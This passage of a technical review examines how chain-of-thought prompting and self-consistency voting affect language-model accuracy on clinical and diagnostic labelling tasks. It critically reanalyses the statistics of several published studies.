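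When the model was given only its own summary of the case, accuracy was 56.2%, about the same as the baseline. Sonoda and colleagues suggest that the summary may have lost some details, or that it helps to have the case in two forms. Repeating the original case word for word might also have helped, but they didn't test this.

### Mathematics, logic and everything else

The early successes of CoT were mostly in arithmetic and puzzles. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked how far these successes extend to other tasks. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 1,218 comparisons of CoT with direct answering in 110 of them. CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, by 12.3 points in mathematics and by 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks combined, the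 average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without it.

Published papers may favour methods that worked, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets. CoT again helped a great deal with school mathematics, moderately with puzzles that require applying logical rules, and hardly at all with commonsense questions or reading comprehension.

MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, including medicine. As much as 95% of the total gain from CoT on MMLU came from items where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign, which is a crude but effective marker of calculation.

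Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits a natural and widely accepted formal system, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. They separated planning a solution (turning the question into equations) from executing it (solving the equations), and found that chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting mainly improves execution. Having a program solve the model's equations worked better than having the model solve them with CoT.

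By this definition, some diagnostic tasks are much more symbolic than others. Once the model has the right sums, most of the RECIST case is symbolic, and a few lines of code would do the arithmetic without error. Diagnosing metabolic syndrome requires reading for five findings and then applying a simple logical rule, that at least three are present. There is no agreed formal system for telling epilepsy from functional seizures by how a patient talks about their seizures, so the meta-analysis gives little reason to expect chain-of-thought prompting to improve accuracy on that task.

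People also do worse on some tasks when they deliberate. Describing a face in words, for instance, can make it harder to recognise later. In *Mind Your Step* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues gave language models such tasks from psychology. Reasoning made models markedly worse at learning the hidden pattern behind strings of letters, recognising faces and learning categories that have exceptions. In the largest gap, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. CoT did not harm the models on three other tasks where deliberation harms people, so human psychology is only a rough guide to when CoT will hurt accuracy.

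Experienced doctors recognise some rashes and X-rays at a glance, much as people recognise faces. CoT might therefore reduce accuracy in those diagnoses too, but the psychological tasks don't test that.

### Ninety-five models on clinical text

In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on medical material. They gave 95 models 87 tasks built from hospital records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Some tasks required a diagnosis. In others, the models had to extract terms and events from notes, assign codes, answer questions or write summaries.

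The "zero-shot" prompt asked for only the answer. The CoT prompt asked the model to solve the task step by step and give a detailed analysis before the result. Temperature was 0 for both prompts. A model's overall score was its average score across the tasks.

With CoT, 82 of the 95 models (86.3%) scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model, fell from 44.8 to 43.3, DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1, and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7. The other 13 models improved by at most 2.2 points. The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the lower scores. Wu and colleagues tried five pairs of prompts on four models, and CoT lowered the score in all 20 comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.4 points.

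They then looked for conditions under which the losses were larger. The first was the strength of the model. They ranked the models by their answer-only scores, divided them into fifths and averaged the relative loss in each. The last column shows the loss in points, averaged from the individual scores they published:

| Models, by answer-only score | Relative loss with CoT | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
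| Top fifth | 5.8% | 2.4 |
| Second fifth | 6.7% | 2.6 |
| Third fifth | 7.2% | 2.4 |
| Fourth fifth | 8.6% | 2.4 |
| Bottom fifth | 9.9% | under 2 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting reduces accuracy more in weaker models, and report a linear relationship with an R² of 0.973, where R² is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. Fitting a line to the five percentages in the table gives exactly this value, so it describes five averages rather than the 95 individual models, which vary far more. Within the third fifth, one small Qwen3 model gained 6.3% and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama lost 26.4%.

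The trend also depends on measuring the loss as a percentage of the starting score. A loss of 2 points is 4.5% of a score of 44 but 11% of a score of 18. In points, the weakest models lost the least. CoT lowered the scores of most groups of models by about the same number of points, which is a larger share of a low score.

The second condition was the length of the reasoning. For four models, the researchers sorted each task's cases by the number of words in the model's reasoning and compared CoT with the answer-only prompt on the same cases. GPT-4o's relative loss with CoT grew from roughly 5% on the cases with the shortest reasoning to 15% on those with the longest. For Me-LLaMA, a medical model, the loss grew from about 5% to 22%.

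Comparing the same cases helps account for difficulty, but it doesn't prove that length reduced accuracy. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a study of difficult benchmarks in which wrong responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones. To separate cause from effect, an experimenter would have to control the length, for example by asking for at most 50 words on a random half of the cases.

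Third, the loss from CoT was smaller when the reasoning kept closely to the case, by either of two measures. Wu and colleagues used a program to extract the medical concepts from the case and from the reasoning. Coverage is the share of the case's concepts that appear in the reasoning. Overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of different concepts in the two texts together. If a case mentions ten concepts and the reasoning mentions eight, six of them from the case, coverage is 6/10 and overlap is 6/12.

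This fits the idea that invented or irrelevant material causes models to make errors, but low overlap may also partly reflect cases that require an inference, which are harder anyway. The correct diagnosis is often a disease that the case never names, so a model that correctly proposes lupus, for example, introduces a new concept and lowers its overlap with the case.

OpenAI's o3 also checked the reasoning of four models for errors on two diagnostic tasks and one that asked whether patients would die. It found false or unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and in 23% to 28% of those from the other three. A clinician who reviewed a sample agreed with o3 on about 97% of the claims it had flagged as unsupported. One recurring mistake was treating a past illness as current. This shows that models invent facts while reasoning, but the answer-only prompt leaves no reasoning to check, so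 it is unknown how often the same misreadings affected the direct answers.

### What the losses measure

Many of the 95 models, including DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, and a "zero-shot" prompt doesn't stop them from reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that such models may continue to reason even when told to answer directly. For these models, the experiment therefore compared an answer alone with an analysis followed by an answer, both given after reasoning.

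The Qwen3 models allow a better comparison, because users can switch their thinking on or off. Wu and colleagues tested both modes with both prompts. These are the overall scores of the larger models:

| Model | Thinking off: answer only → CoT | Thinking on: answer only → CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 → 33.3 | 40.0 → 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 → 34.6 | 40.2 → 37.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.2 → 36.9 | 40.9 → 39.4 |
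| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 → 32.8 | 41.0 → 34.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 → 38.0 | 41.6 → 40.1 |

With the answer-only prompt, switching thinking on raised all five scores, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Reasoning before the answer therefore helped on these clinical tasks when the models reasoned as they had learned to in training. Asking for an analysis in the reply lowered the score in nine of the ten comparisons. Qwen3-32B lost about 6.5 points whether or not thinking was on, which suggests that much of the loss came from something about its replies rather than from the quality of its reasoning.

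One possibility is that the scoring program couldn't read some of the replies. A model that writes a long analysis is more likely to run out of space, omit the final answer or put it in the wrong format. The judge classed 97% of Me-LLaMA's chains as incomplete, a category that included replies that broke off or lacked the required fields. In their analysis of medical concepts, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave valid answers more than 90% of the time with CoT, so some models evidently didn't. If even 5% of a model's replies became unreadable, a score of 42 would drop to about 40, and a 2-point loss is close to the average in this experiment.

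Scoring free text is another problem. Question answering and summaries were scored with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a reply shares with a reference text. If a model phrases its final answer differently after a long analysis, its ROUGE score can fall even when the answer is just as correct.

Wu and colleagues don't report how CoT affects the classification tasks alone, which are scored on accuracy. That figure would be the most useful one for diagnosis. Their overall averages combine accuracy, F1 and ROUGE, so the 86.3% describes clinical text tasks in general and doesn't establish that CoT makes most models worse at choosing a diagnosis.

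The rheumatology and diabetes experiments in the previous section found no clear benefit from CoT. They give independent reasons to doubt that CoT helps much with labelling hospital records, but there is also little evidence that it greatly reduces accuracy.

### Faulty computers and lesions of the mouth

Outside medicine, CoT has done better on at least one labelling task. In *Evaluating LLMs and Prompting Strategies for Automated Hardware Diagnosis from Textual User-Reports*, Caminha, Silva and colleagues (2025) used 853 descriptions of computer faults, such as "My screen is flickering". They collected some from IT professionals and online forums and generated others artificially. The model had to choose one of eight components, including memory, storage, battery and video card. Every prompt listed the components and briefly described the problems typical of each. The CoT version added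 a request to explain the reasoning first.

CoT raised F1 in 20 of the 29 models, but in half of those by less than 0.01. These are some of the results:

| Model | Direct | CoT | CoT with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.767 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.709 | 0.752 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.736 | 0.758 | 0.739 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.742 | 0.761 | 0.741 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.749 | 0.751 | 0.749 |
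| Yi 34B | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.734 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.729 | 0.724 | 0.682 |

The clearest gains, about 0.02 to 0.04, were in capable instruction-tuned models. Scores for the five reasoning models tested, which are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, changed by less than 0.01. Caminha and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 0.015 for each score but no paired comparison, so the gain for any single model is uncertain. The largest changes were in very small models and had more to do with answer format than with diagnosis.

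Adding three solved examples to the CoT prompt cut the gain by at least half for the first four models in the table. Each example gave a clear-cut report and then two or three sentences of reasoning that quickly settled on one component. The models may have copied this short reasoning instead of comparing the candidates. The paper's "few-shot" prompt contains the same examples and reasoning, so its few-shot scores don't come from examples with labels alone.

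The study of oral diagnosis is much weaker evidence for CoT, although it is often counted as another success. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a photograph and a short history for each of 300 mouth lesions, and compared its first choice with the biopsy result. The model was right in 49% of cases with a direct prompt and 55% with a CoT prompt. Two specialists, whose probability estimates the researchers averaged, reached 61%. When any of three suggestions counted, the scores were 70% with the direct prompt, 82% with CoT and 76% for the specialists. None of these overall differences was statistically significant.

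The CoT prompt included an instruction to reason silently and output only the diagnoses with their probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so it probably reasoned before answering with either prompt, and neither prompt required written steps.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. A gap of 6 points in 300 cases is 18 cases, but in the paired comparison the two prompts gave different results on only six cases, four in favour of CoT and two in favour of the direct prompt. A net difference of two cases equals 6 points only in a sample of about 33. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the p-values are unreliable and the size of the effect is in doubt.

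In Hassanein and colleagues' study, chain-of-thought prompting improved the first diagnosis only for easy lesions, where the number of correct answers rose from 36 to 57 of 84. The two prompts had identical scores for lesions of medium difficulty (72 of 108) and high difficulty (36 of 108). These results are evidence against their suggestion that stepwise reasoning helps with complex cases.

### Which tasks are likely to gain

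The best predictor so far of whether chain-of-thought prompting improves accuracy is whether the label follows from a calculation or a formal rule with several parts. More than a thousand comparisons support this, and a plausible mechanism is that the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step.

The hardware results show that CoT can improve accuracy on tasks that require no calculation. The components in the prompt have overlapping symptoms. For example, a computer that keeps crashing could have bad memory, a failing motherboard or an overheating processor. A model that writes out the candidates can check each against its description. If this explains the gain, CoT should help most with reports that fit several components and hardly at all with reports that point to one, such as "no sound from the speakers". Caminha and colleagues don't break down their results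 this way, so the explanation is a guess.

Any explanation would also need to account for the diabetes study, where the types also overlap and CoT didn't beat the direct question on average. Sprague and colleagues looked for features of their non-mathematical questions that would predict a gain and found none.

A better test would change one feature of a task and keep the rest the same. With RECIST, one version of each case could give the three sums (80, 50 and 62 mm) and another could give the percentage changes (down 22.5% from baseline, up 24% from the smallest sum). If CoT helps only with the first version, the benefit comes from doing the arithmetic. If it helps just as much with the second, the benefit comes from choosing the right reference point.

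## Self-consistency: voting over repeated answers

A model may make an error in its chain of thought on one run and avoid it on the next. Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs the model several times on the same question and takes the most common label, which corrects some of these errors.

If *aᵢ* is the label from run *i*, the result is the label *a* that maximises Σᵢ 1(*aᵢ* = *a*), the number of runs that ended in *a*. Experimenters also need a rule for ties, such as choosing one of the tied labels at random.

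Until then, researchers had usually run CoT prompts once at temperature 0. This produces a single chain, whose answer may not be the one the model reaches most often. Suppose the likeliest chain for our RECIST patient has a probability of 20% and ends in SD, two others with 10% each also end in SD, and four with 15% each end in PD. The model then answers PD on 60% of runs, but following only the likeliest chain gives SD. A direct prompt with a one-token label has no chain to vary, so temperature 0 already returns the most probable label, as would a very large vote.

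On school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. When PaLM had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, CoT lowered accuracy from 84.8% with a direct few-shot prompt to 79.1%, but adding voting raised it to 86.3%.

### When a vote beats a single answer

Take a case with two possible labels, and let *p* be the probability that a single run gets it right. A majority of five runs is right if three, four or five of them are:

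P(majority right) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to get exactly three and exactly four right answers out of five, respectively. The majority is right with probability 0.683 if *p* is 0.6 and 0.317 if *p* is 0.4, so voting lowers accuracy in the second case.

A test set contains both kinds of case. Here 70% of the cases have a *p* of 0.6 and 30% have a *p* of 0.4:

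| Votes | Cases with *p* = 0.6 | Cases with *p* = 0.4 | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 54.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 57.3% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 63.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70% |

As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the model's most common answer is correct. Voting therefore removes random errors but makes systematic ones more consistent. If the proportions were reversed, so that the most common answer was wrong in 70% of cases, accuracy would fall from 46% with one answer to 43% with five votes, and eventually to 30%.

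Accuracy can also rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose *p* is 0.9 for the 60% of cases that are easy and 0.45 for the rest. A single answer is right 72% of the time. With five votes, accuracy rises to 99% on the easy cases and drops only to 41% on the hard ones, so overall accuracy rises to 76%. With 101 votes, overall accuracy falls to about 66%, and it approaches 60% as more votes are added. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports this pattern on real exam questions, where extra votes improved accuracy on easy questions and reduced it on difficult ones.

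However, the number of cases that voting harms can be misleading, because average accuracy can rise even when most cases get worse. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single answer, a vote of 64 lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions but raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, because the losses are often small and some of the gains are large. A question that the model gets right 5% of the time can lose only 5 points, while one that it gets right 45% of the time can gain up to 55 if the wrong answers are split among several alternatives.

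### Several labels and free-text diagnoses

With more than two labels, the right label wins the vote if it is more common than any single wrong label, even without a majority. The effect of voting therefore depends on how the model's errors are spread across the wrong labels. Suppose a model gives the right label on 40% of runs. If three wrong labels share the rest equally, at 20% each, five votes raise accuracy to 51%, and unlimited votes raise it to 100%. If the model still gives the right label on 40% of runs, but one wrong label takes 50% and another 10%, five votes lower accuracy to 39%, and unlimited votes lower it to 0%.

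One measure of that spread is the probability that two wrong answers to the same case match, which is 33% for the model with scattered errors and 72% for the other. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, estimated this probability from eight samples per problem on five mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests. Two sizes of Qwen3 answered with thinking on and off, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions. Thinking made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons. On the graduate-level science questions, for example, the probability for the 8B model rose from 65% to 77%.

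If the model answers in free text, synonyms can split the vote. Five replies might be "heart attack", "acute myocardial infarction", "MI", "pericarditis" and "pericarditis". A program that compares strings would return pericarditis, although three of the five replies mean heart attack. Lowering the temperature may not solve this. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that the wording of medical answers varied substantially between runs even at a temperature of 0.2.

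The rule for matching diagnosis names can change which answer wins the vote, so researchers should set it before they see which answers are correct. Universal self-consistency, an extension of the method, replaces the count with a language model that selects the reply most consistent with the others, but the result then depends on that model's judgement.

### What counts as a separate vote

The calculations above assume that the runs are independent given the case. In *LLM-Assisted Interpretation of Kinematic Gait Data in Children with Cerebral Palsy*, researchers sent each child's data to the model three times in separate calls, with no conversation history, to keep the runs independent. They accepted a decision if at least two of the three runs agreed and recorded the result as inconclusive if all three differed.

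Some researchers instead ask the model to answer the same question ten times in a single reply. This isn't self-consistency, because the model generates each later answer with the earlier ones already in its context and may copy them, so ten matching answers could amount to only one vote.

Voting over reordered options, which researchers have tried with MedGemma, targets a different error. If a model tends to choose option A whatever diagnosis is listed there, ordinary self-consistency will return A more reliably. Changing the order before each run and counting the diagnoses instead of the letters spreads that preference over all the options. The order of the options may matter a great deal. Althoubi cites an experiment in which shuffling them cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

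Wang and colleagues also reordered the solved examples in the prompt 40 times and took a vote over the answers at temperature 0. On the school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of LaMDA, another Google model, from 17.1% to 19.2%. Voting over 40 chains sampled from one fixed prompt instead raised it to 27.7%.

Pooling different models can correct an error that one model makes every time, if the others don't share it. *Comparative performance of contemporary multimodal large language models in retinal imaging* describes a vote among six models on 226 questions. At least four models agreed on 182 questions, and their answer was right on 163 of those, which is 90% of the questions with a group answer and 72% of all questions. Taking the most common answer, even without a majority, gave 182 right answers, or 81% of all questions. All six models were wrong on eight questions, so no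 vote among them could have helped there. Models from the same family are also likely to share errors. For this reason, *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, which polled 34 models, warns against treating each model's answer as independent evidence.

*Pyramid Framework* (2025) combines repeated sampling with pooling. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus supplied candidate diagnoses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet merged them over several rounds. On 170 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 35.7% for Sonnet with a single CoT prompt. Sonnet read the candidates and could choose a diagnosis that few of the samples had named, so this was not a vote. The variety of models was not clearly responsible for the gain, since the branch that sampled several models reached 44.1% and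 the branch that sampled only Sonnet reached 44.7%. The full procedure generated about 74,000 tokens per case, nearly 100 times as many as one CoT answer.

### Tumour response in 142 reports

Mergen and colleagues tested self-consistency on 142 real RECIST radiology reports. They removed the response category from each report and had the instruction-tuned model Llama 3.3 70B restore it. The reports included the baseline and smallest measurements. The model could answer with one of the four response categories or with "baseline" for a scan that serves as the starting point.

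The direct prompt ran once at temperature 0. The CoT prompt ran five times at temperature 0.7, and the final answer was chosen by majority vote. The direct prompt had an accuracy of 72% and a macro-F1 of 0.68, compared with 81% and 0.76 for CoT with voting. The study doesn't separate the effect of CoT from that of voting, because it reports no result for a single CoT answer. It could have reported the average accuracy of the five individual answers without further runs.

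The recall figures in the paper give the number of correct answers in each category:

| Correct label | Reports | Direct prompt | CoT with five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32 | 27 | 17 |
| Complete response | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Partial response | 58 | 46 | 50 |
| Stable disease | 35 | 14 | 33 |
| Progressive disease | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 142 | 102 | 115 |

These counts contradict the paper's p-value of 0.0000 for the overall gain. CoT with voting must have fixed at least 23 errors (19 in stable disease and 4 in partial response) and made at least 10 new ones on the baseline scans. A split of 23 to 10 gives a McNemar p-value of about 0.035, and any further changes in both directions would make it larger. Mergen and colleagues made three comparisons, and correcting for them raises the p-value to at least 0.105, so the overall gain is not statistically significant by their own standard.

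The evidence is much stronger for the 110 follow-up scans, where the number of correct answers rose from 75 (68%) to 98 (89%). Even if the two methods disagreed as often as the counts allow, with 35 errors fixed and 12 new ones made, the p-value would be about 0.001. This subset was chosen after the results were known, so some caution is needed, but there is good reason to look at it separately because follow-up scans require a calculation, the kind of task on which CoT has its best record. A baseline scan requires only recognising that there is no earlier scan to compare it with. The prompt didn't define the labels, and if most chains misread a baseline scan in the same way, voting can't correct the error.

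Few-shot prompting with five examples per category was 65% accurate, worse than the direct prompt. The two scores come from different sets of reports, because the few-shot test excluded the 25 reports used as examples, leaving 117. The model labelled 19 of the 117 as complete responses, but only one was. The other 18 made up almost half of its 41 errors. Complete responses were a fifth of the examples but less than 1% of the test reports, which may have led the model to overuse the label. Each example also contained at most 450 characters of a report, which may have been too few to show the measurements.

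### Picture descriptions and medical images

A cleaner test of voting keeps the prompt the same and changes only the number of runs. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* (Kleiman, 2026) did this with 25 transcripts of people describing the "Cookie Theft" picture. Five models judged which of 22 details, such as the overflowing sink, each speaker had mentioned. This scoring is a step towards assessing cognition but doesn't itself produce a diagnosis.

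With a few-shot CoT prompt, the models made an average of 1.25 errors per transcript on a single run. Taking the median of three runs, which for yes-or-no answers is the same as a majority vote, reduced this to 1.19, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.36). The models made 1.58 errors with the CoT prompt without examples, so adding examples helped more than voting did. The three runs gave very similar scores, so there was little random error for a vote to remove. Three is also a small number of runs for a vote, and 25 transcripts are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

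Byun, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time-Scaling for Zero-Shot Diagnosis with Visual-Language Reasoning*, sampled 16 responses per image from an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. In their own method, the model described the image without being asked for a diagnosis, and a second step labelled each description as diseased or normal. The image's score was the share of descriptions labelled diseased.

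They measured performance with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is what chance would give.

| AUC, 1 sample → 16 samples | Colon tissue | Retina |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.557 → 0.562 | 0.607 → 0.707 |
| CoT | 0.475 → 0.529 | 0.580 → 0.672 |
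| Describe, then diagnose | 0.544 → 0.653 | 0.570 → 0.705 |

All six values rose, but that doesn't show that the majority label became more accurate. Suppose a model outputs "diseased" on 80% of runs for every diseased image and on 60% of runs for every normal one. With one sample, the AUC is 0.60 and balanced accuracy is 60%. With unlimited samples, every diseased image scores 0.8 and every normal one scores 0.6, so the AUC is 1. But the majority label is then "diseased" for every image, so balanced accuracy drops to 50%.

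A cutoff of 70% instead of 50% would classify every image in this example correctly. Repeated sampling can therefore provide useful information that a majority vote discards. Researchers would need labelled images to find the right cutoff, and should report accuracy on a separate set of images.

### Smaller gains in stronger models

*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 models on mathematics and on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of the mathematics problems with one CoT answer and 99.6% with 15 samples, using about 15 times as many tokens. The smaller Flash-Lite model gained 0.4 points on the document questions from 20 samples. A second model chose among the answers in these experiments, so the results don't show the effect of a plain vote.

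The extra samples added 1.6 points out of a possible 2, which removed four fifths of the errors. Measuring gains as a share of the remaining errors also matters when comparing models. In Althoubi's results on one set of mathematics problems, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, but it removed a quarter of the errors in both groups.

In diagnosis there are usually more errors left to correct, yet voting may still add little. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, used 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean quiz site. The first three models below are reasoning models. The table gives the number of correct answers:

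| Model | First answer | 5 votes | 10 votes | 20 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 | 70 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 64 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46 | 49 | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 44 | 43 | 44 |

Only Claude's improvement was significant (p = 0.01), and it would barely remain significant after correcting for testing four models. The first answer is a single random draw, so the average accuracy of all 20 answers would have been a steadier baseline.

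GPT-5 got about 30 cases wrong, which left plenty of room for improvement. But it and the other models mostly repeated their own answers when given the same case again, so many of the errors were probably systematic. Voting can add little when a model is nearly always right or makes the same mistakes every time.

### The vote share as a measure of confidence

Even if voting doesn't change the answer, the share of runs that agree on it might indicate how far to trust it. A hospital could accept unanimous answers and send cases with split votes to a specialist. Wang and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy rose together on school mathematics problems and suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

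Agreement measures how consistently a model gives an answer, even when that answer is a systematic error. In the earlier example with *p* at 0.6 or 0.4, the winning label's share approaches 60% as votes are added, whether the label is right or wrong. With five votes, unanimous answers would be right 65% of the time, not much better than the 57% for all answers.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) audited 265,000 samples, 50 for each question and setting. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer in more than 80% of its samples, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Bahuguna found that a small Llama model's highest-agreement answers were right only 28.6% of the time, less often than its lowest-agreement answers.

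The vote share distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better on Han and colleagues' ultrasound cases. The probability that a correct answer had a higher vote share than a wrong one was 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.74 for GPT-5 and 0.67 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It was 0.58 for GPT-4o, not significantly better than chance. Multiplying the vote share by the model's own stated confidence raised these figures slightly, to between 0.63 and 0.83, but with 94 cases the improvement could be due to chance.

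These figures measure how well the vote share ranks answers. An answer with 90% of the votes doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right, and a hospital would have to check how often such answers are right on its own labelled cases. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested several ways of estimating confidence on medical consultations and found the results unstable. One difficulty is that the same symptoms can fit several diseases, so twenty runs may all name the most common one when the patient hasn't yet had the test that would distinguish it from the others.

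Weighting the votes by confidence has been no more successful. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote.

### Cost

Five samples require about five times as many output tokens as one, although running them in parallel avoids most of the extra waiting. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10 samples, which gave most of the benefit in their experiments.

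Once three of five planned votes agree, the rest can't change the result, so stopping there saves money. In a two-label case, reaching three matching votes takes 3.2 samples on average when *p* is 0.95 and 4.1 when *p* is 0.6.

Larger savings would come from knowing which cases need a vote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, calculated what a perfect rule for deciding when to vote could achieve with two small models on mathematics problems. Compared with always taking five votes, voting only where it helped would have raised accuracy by a relative 9% to 74% and used only 23% to 30% as much computation. But their rule relied on knowing the correct answers.

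Bahuguna tested a practical rule that takes eight samples, accepts the leading answer if at least 75% of them agree, and otherwise votes over the full 64. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rule averaged 40 samples per question and reached 36.8% accuracy, compared with 36.9% when always using 64. It used over a third fewer samples but didn't avoid the questions on which voting lowered accuracy.

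## Why the same prompt helps one model and harms another

Wu and colleagues tested 95 models on the same cases, and the same request for reasoning helped some models and harmed others. The cases were identical, so the difference must come from the models, from how the researchers read the answers, or from chance.

A simple formula helps to sort the possible explanations. Suppose a model reasons without being asked on a share *r* of cases. It is right with probability *q* when it reasons and *d* when it answers at once. A prompt that makes it reason every time then changes its accuracy by

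(1 − *r*)(*q* − *d*)

Suppose a model is right on 80% of cases when it reasons step by step and 60% when it answers directly. A chain-of-thought prompt then adds 20 points if the model never reasons unprompted, 2 points if it already reasons on 90% of cases, and nothing if it always reasons. A model too weak to reason reliably is less accurate when it reasons than when it answers directly, so the prompt lowers its accuracy. If a model is already right on 95% of cases when it answers directly, the gain can't exceed 5 points. If it lacks the medical knowledge, it is about equally accurate either way, and the prompt makes little difference.

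The formula assumes that the prompt doesn't change how well the model reasons and that every answer can be scored. Both assumptions can fail. Solved examples may lead a model to reason in a way that works poorly for it, and some models don't follow the requested format or don't answer at all.

### Differences between models that may be chance

In the earlier paired comparison, two prompts gave different results on 17 of 100 cases, so the measured gain has a standard error of about 4 points. If a prompt has the same true effect on two models, their measured gains will still differ by 6 points or more about a third of the time. When a paper tests ten models on 100 cases, some will almost certainly appear to benefit more than others, even if the true effect is the same for all of them.

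A gain that is significant in one model and not in another does not prove that the models differ, though it is often taken to. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records, added a patient's related illnesses to the prompt and measured the share of relevant findings each model picked out. This recall rose by 4.4 points in GLM 5 (p < 0.001) and by 2.0 points in GPT 5.3 (p = 0.09), and fell by 1.8 points in Opus 4.6 (p = 0.38). Only GLM 5's change is significant, but its gain is just 2.4 points larger than GPT 5.3's.

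To find out whether a prompt's effect depends on the model, a study should test for an interaction between prompt and model. Few studies report this test. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* reports it for prompts that gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 the skin type of the patient in a photograph. Over 5,248 evaluations, Gemini was clearly more accurate, but there was no sign that the prompts affected the two models differently (p = 0.889).

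### ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 on chest cases

Some differences are too large to be chance. Cesur and Güneş (2024), in *Optimizing Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT*, gave two models the written history and imaging findings of 124 thoracic radiology cases, first with no instruction and then with five prompts. These are the numbers of correct diagnoses:

| Prompt | ChatGPT 3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Case alone | 31 (25%) | 66 (53.2%) |
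| "Hypothetical physician", step by step | 52 | 66 |
| One-sentence request for a diagnosis | 56 | 73 |
| The same, mentioning history and imaging | 59 | 69 |
| The same, with the role of an experienced professor | 66 | 74 |
| The same, with instructions to analyse thoroughly | 70 (56.5%) | 74 (59.7%) |

With the most elaborate prompt, ChatGPT 3.5 gave 39 more correct answers and GPT-4 only 8 more. This nearly eliminated the difference between the two models, and what remained was not statistically significant (p = 0.55).

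Much of ChatGPT 3.5's gain probably came from a clearer statement of the task rather than from better medical reasoning. The researchers had removed questions such as "What are the findings?" from the cases. Given only the remaining text, ChatGPT 3.5 failed to answer 41 times, while GPT-4 answered every case. Adding a one-sentence request for a diagnosis accounts for 25 of ChatGPT 3.5's 39 extra correct answers.

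The other 14 came from prompts that assigned a role and told the model to be careful, which added no medical facts. The improvement from the one-sentence request to the richest prompt was significant (p = 0.01), so ChatGPT 3.5 evidently had some knowledge that it didn't use when given the plain request. GPT-4 gained one case from the same additions.

The only prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning had the lowest accuracy of the five for both models. Cesur and Güneş call their last addition an "exemplar", but it contains no solved case, so the study did not test few-shot prompting. They also ran all 124 cases for each prompt in a single chat, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones. One run per prompt is too few to rank prompts whose scores differ by three or four cases.

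### Models that reason without being asked

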